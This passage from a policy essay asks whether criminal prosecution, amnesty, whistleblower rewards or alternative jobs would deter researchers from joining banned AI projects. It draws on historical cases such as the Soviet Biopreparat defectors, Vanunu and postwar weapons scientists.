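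A vague AI offence could also deter people who train models for safety tests. It could lead researchers to move to the countries whose projects the law was meant to slow down.

### What moves insiders

People inside secret programmes have usually faced more immediate threats than prosecution by a foreign court. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, much of it through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes the programme's capacity to produce 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week and its plans to make plague resistant to Western antibiotics. Many junior staff knew only their own part of the work, and the security service watched those who knew more.

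Two senior scientists eventually left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France in 1989 and said he no longer wanted to work on weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, had believed that the United States had a secret programme too. He visited American sites in December 1991, found no sign of one, resigned soon afterwards and emigrated to the United States. Both men had good reason to tell their new hosts that they had acted out of conscience, but neither was avoiding prosecution for making weapons, because nobody was threatening to prosecute them. Alibek's story suggests that inspections can change scientists' minds if they show that the other side isn't racing.

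Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who lost his job at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona in 1985, gave his photographs of the site to the Sunday Times in 1986 despite the threat of prison. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him, and a court sentenced him to 18 years. He opposed nuclear weapons strongly enough to take the risk, although he also discussed payment with the newspaper. Criminal law probably helped to keep his colleagues quiet, but it was Israel's own law, and it protected the secret programme.

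The test engineer has the same problem. A foreign country might punish him for training the model, but his own would punish him for exposing it, and that threat is more immediate because he lives there.

Germany's weapons scientists had little choice at first. In October 1946 Soviet forces took more than 2,000 German specialists and their families to the Soviet Union, most of them without warning. Others went to the United States, which offered contracts and eventually citizenship. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian held by the Soviets, helped develop a gas centrifuge in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956 he reproduced the work in the West, and the centrifuges that Khan later sold were derived from that design.

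Governments can also badly undermine their own threats by sparing scientists whose knowledge they want. Concentration camp prisoners built Wernher von Braun's V-2 rockets, and thousands of them died. The United States recruited him anyway, and he later designed the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. It also gave immunity in return for data to Shiro Ishii, who had run Japan's biological weapons experiments on prisoners. An engineer who knows this history might conclude that the more he learns about building a dangerous system, the better the deal he can expect afterwards.

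### Are AI researchers easier to deter?

Leading AI researchers are in some respects susceptible to the threat of prosecution. They publish under their own names, attend conferences abroad and often work outside the country where they were born. They depend on visas, foreign colleagues and foreign shareholders. Pay matters too. High pay makes a banned project more tempting, but an engineer with lawful offers at a similar salary gains almost nothing by joining it. If lawful work paid the engineer in the table only $5,000 less, an expected cost of $10,000 would be enough to deter him.

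The threat of prosecution may deter AI researchers more than it deterred Khan's suppliers, who could keep making valves in private for years. A researcher who leaves the open scientific community soon falls behind, and employers would notice a two-year gap on his CV. He may also be young, with decades of work ahead of him, so an arrest warrant that restricts his travel could be a heavy penalty even if he is never arrested.

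A foreign warrant does little to restrict researchers whose own government already limits their travel. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. A warrant may even help such a government, because an engineer who cannot safely leave is less likely to defect.

Belief in a race weakens deterrence further. An engineer who thinks a rival country will build the system anyway sees no benefit in refusing, and may think it his duty to build it first. Someone who expects the winning country to become enormously powerful has little reason to fear its enemies. The threat of prosecution in the United States would not correct such beliefs, which could be sincere but wrong, as Alibek's was.

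The threat of prosecution would probably deter staff at private laboratories in countries that enforce a ban, because they can lose their jobs and their freedom at home and many of their skills are valuable elsewhere. It is much less likely to stop a secret state project. Fear would probably keep some people from joining, especially those who still hoped to work abroad, but the government could still staff the project if enough others joined.

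### Amnesty, rewards and other jobs

An **amnesty** gives people already involved a reason to stop, which the threat of prosecution alone does not. An engineer who expects ten years in prison for what he has already done gains little by resigning. A treaty's members could promise not to prosecute anyone who left a banned project and disclosed it before a fixed date. The date should be final, because people who expect another amnesty will wait for it.

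Prosecutors could also borrow an immunity policy from competition law. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has guaranteed immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses before an investigation begins, provided it meets certain conditions. Each member must therefore worry that another will confess first. This policy would suit a smuggling network, where the freight agent and the broker each know enough to convict the other. It would be less effective inside a state laboratory, where the first person to confess would have to escape the country to benefit.

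**Rewards** for whistleblowers are meant to raise the chance of getting caught, the part of the model best supported by Nagin's research. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 proposed paying people who report chip smuggling between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines. If BIS fined the company in California the maximum of $60 million, its compliance officer could receive between $6 million and $18 million. The sales manager who told her that the customer was fine would know she had this reason to report the sale. Governments would have to guard against false reports. A percentage is also worth little if the fine falls on a broker in Malaysia who never pays it, but governments could solve this by paying a fixed sum instead.

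Vanunu's prison sentence shows why no sum of money would be enough on its own to persuade somebody inside a secret state programme to report it. An engineer there would also need a way out for his family and a safe place to live.

**Alternative jobs** have the best evidence behind them, despite the weaknesses of the Russian survey. From 1991 to 2008 the United States spent more than $1.2 billion trying to keep former Soviet weapons expertise from spreading, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*. Some of the money paid for short research contracts that gave scientists an income and interesting work. But the National Academies warned that such programmes cannot stop determined espionage, and that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage. Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project,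 passed its secrets to the Soviet Union out of political conviction.

Governments would not have to pay most AI researchers, who are expensive, because companies already want people who can build medical or industrial systems. But a broad ban would shrink that demand while putting thousands of researchers out of work. Governments would then have good reason to fund safety research and other permitted projects before the ban took effect, and to open them to foreigners. The test engineer could hear about such an offer at his conference in Europe, unless fear of arrest kept him from attending.
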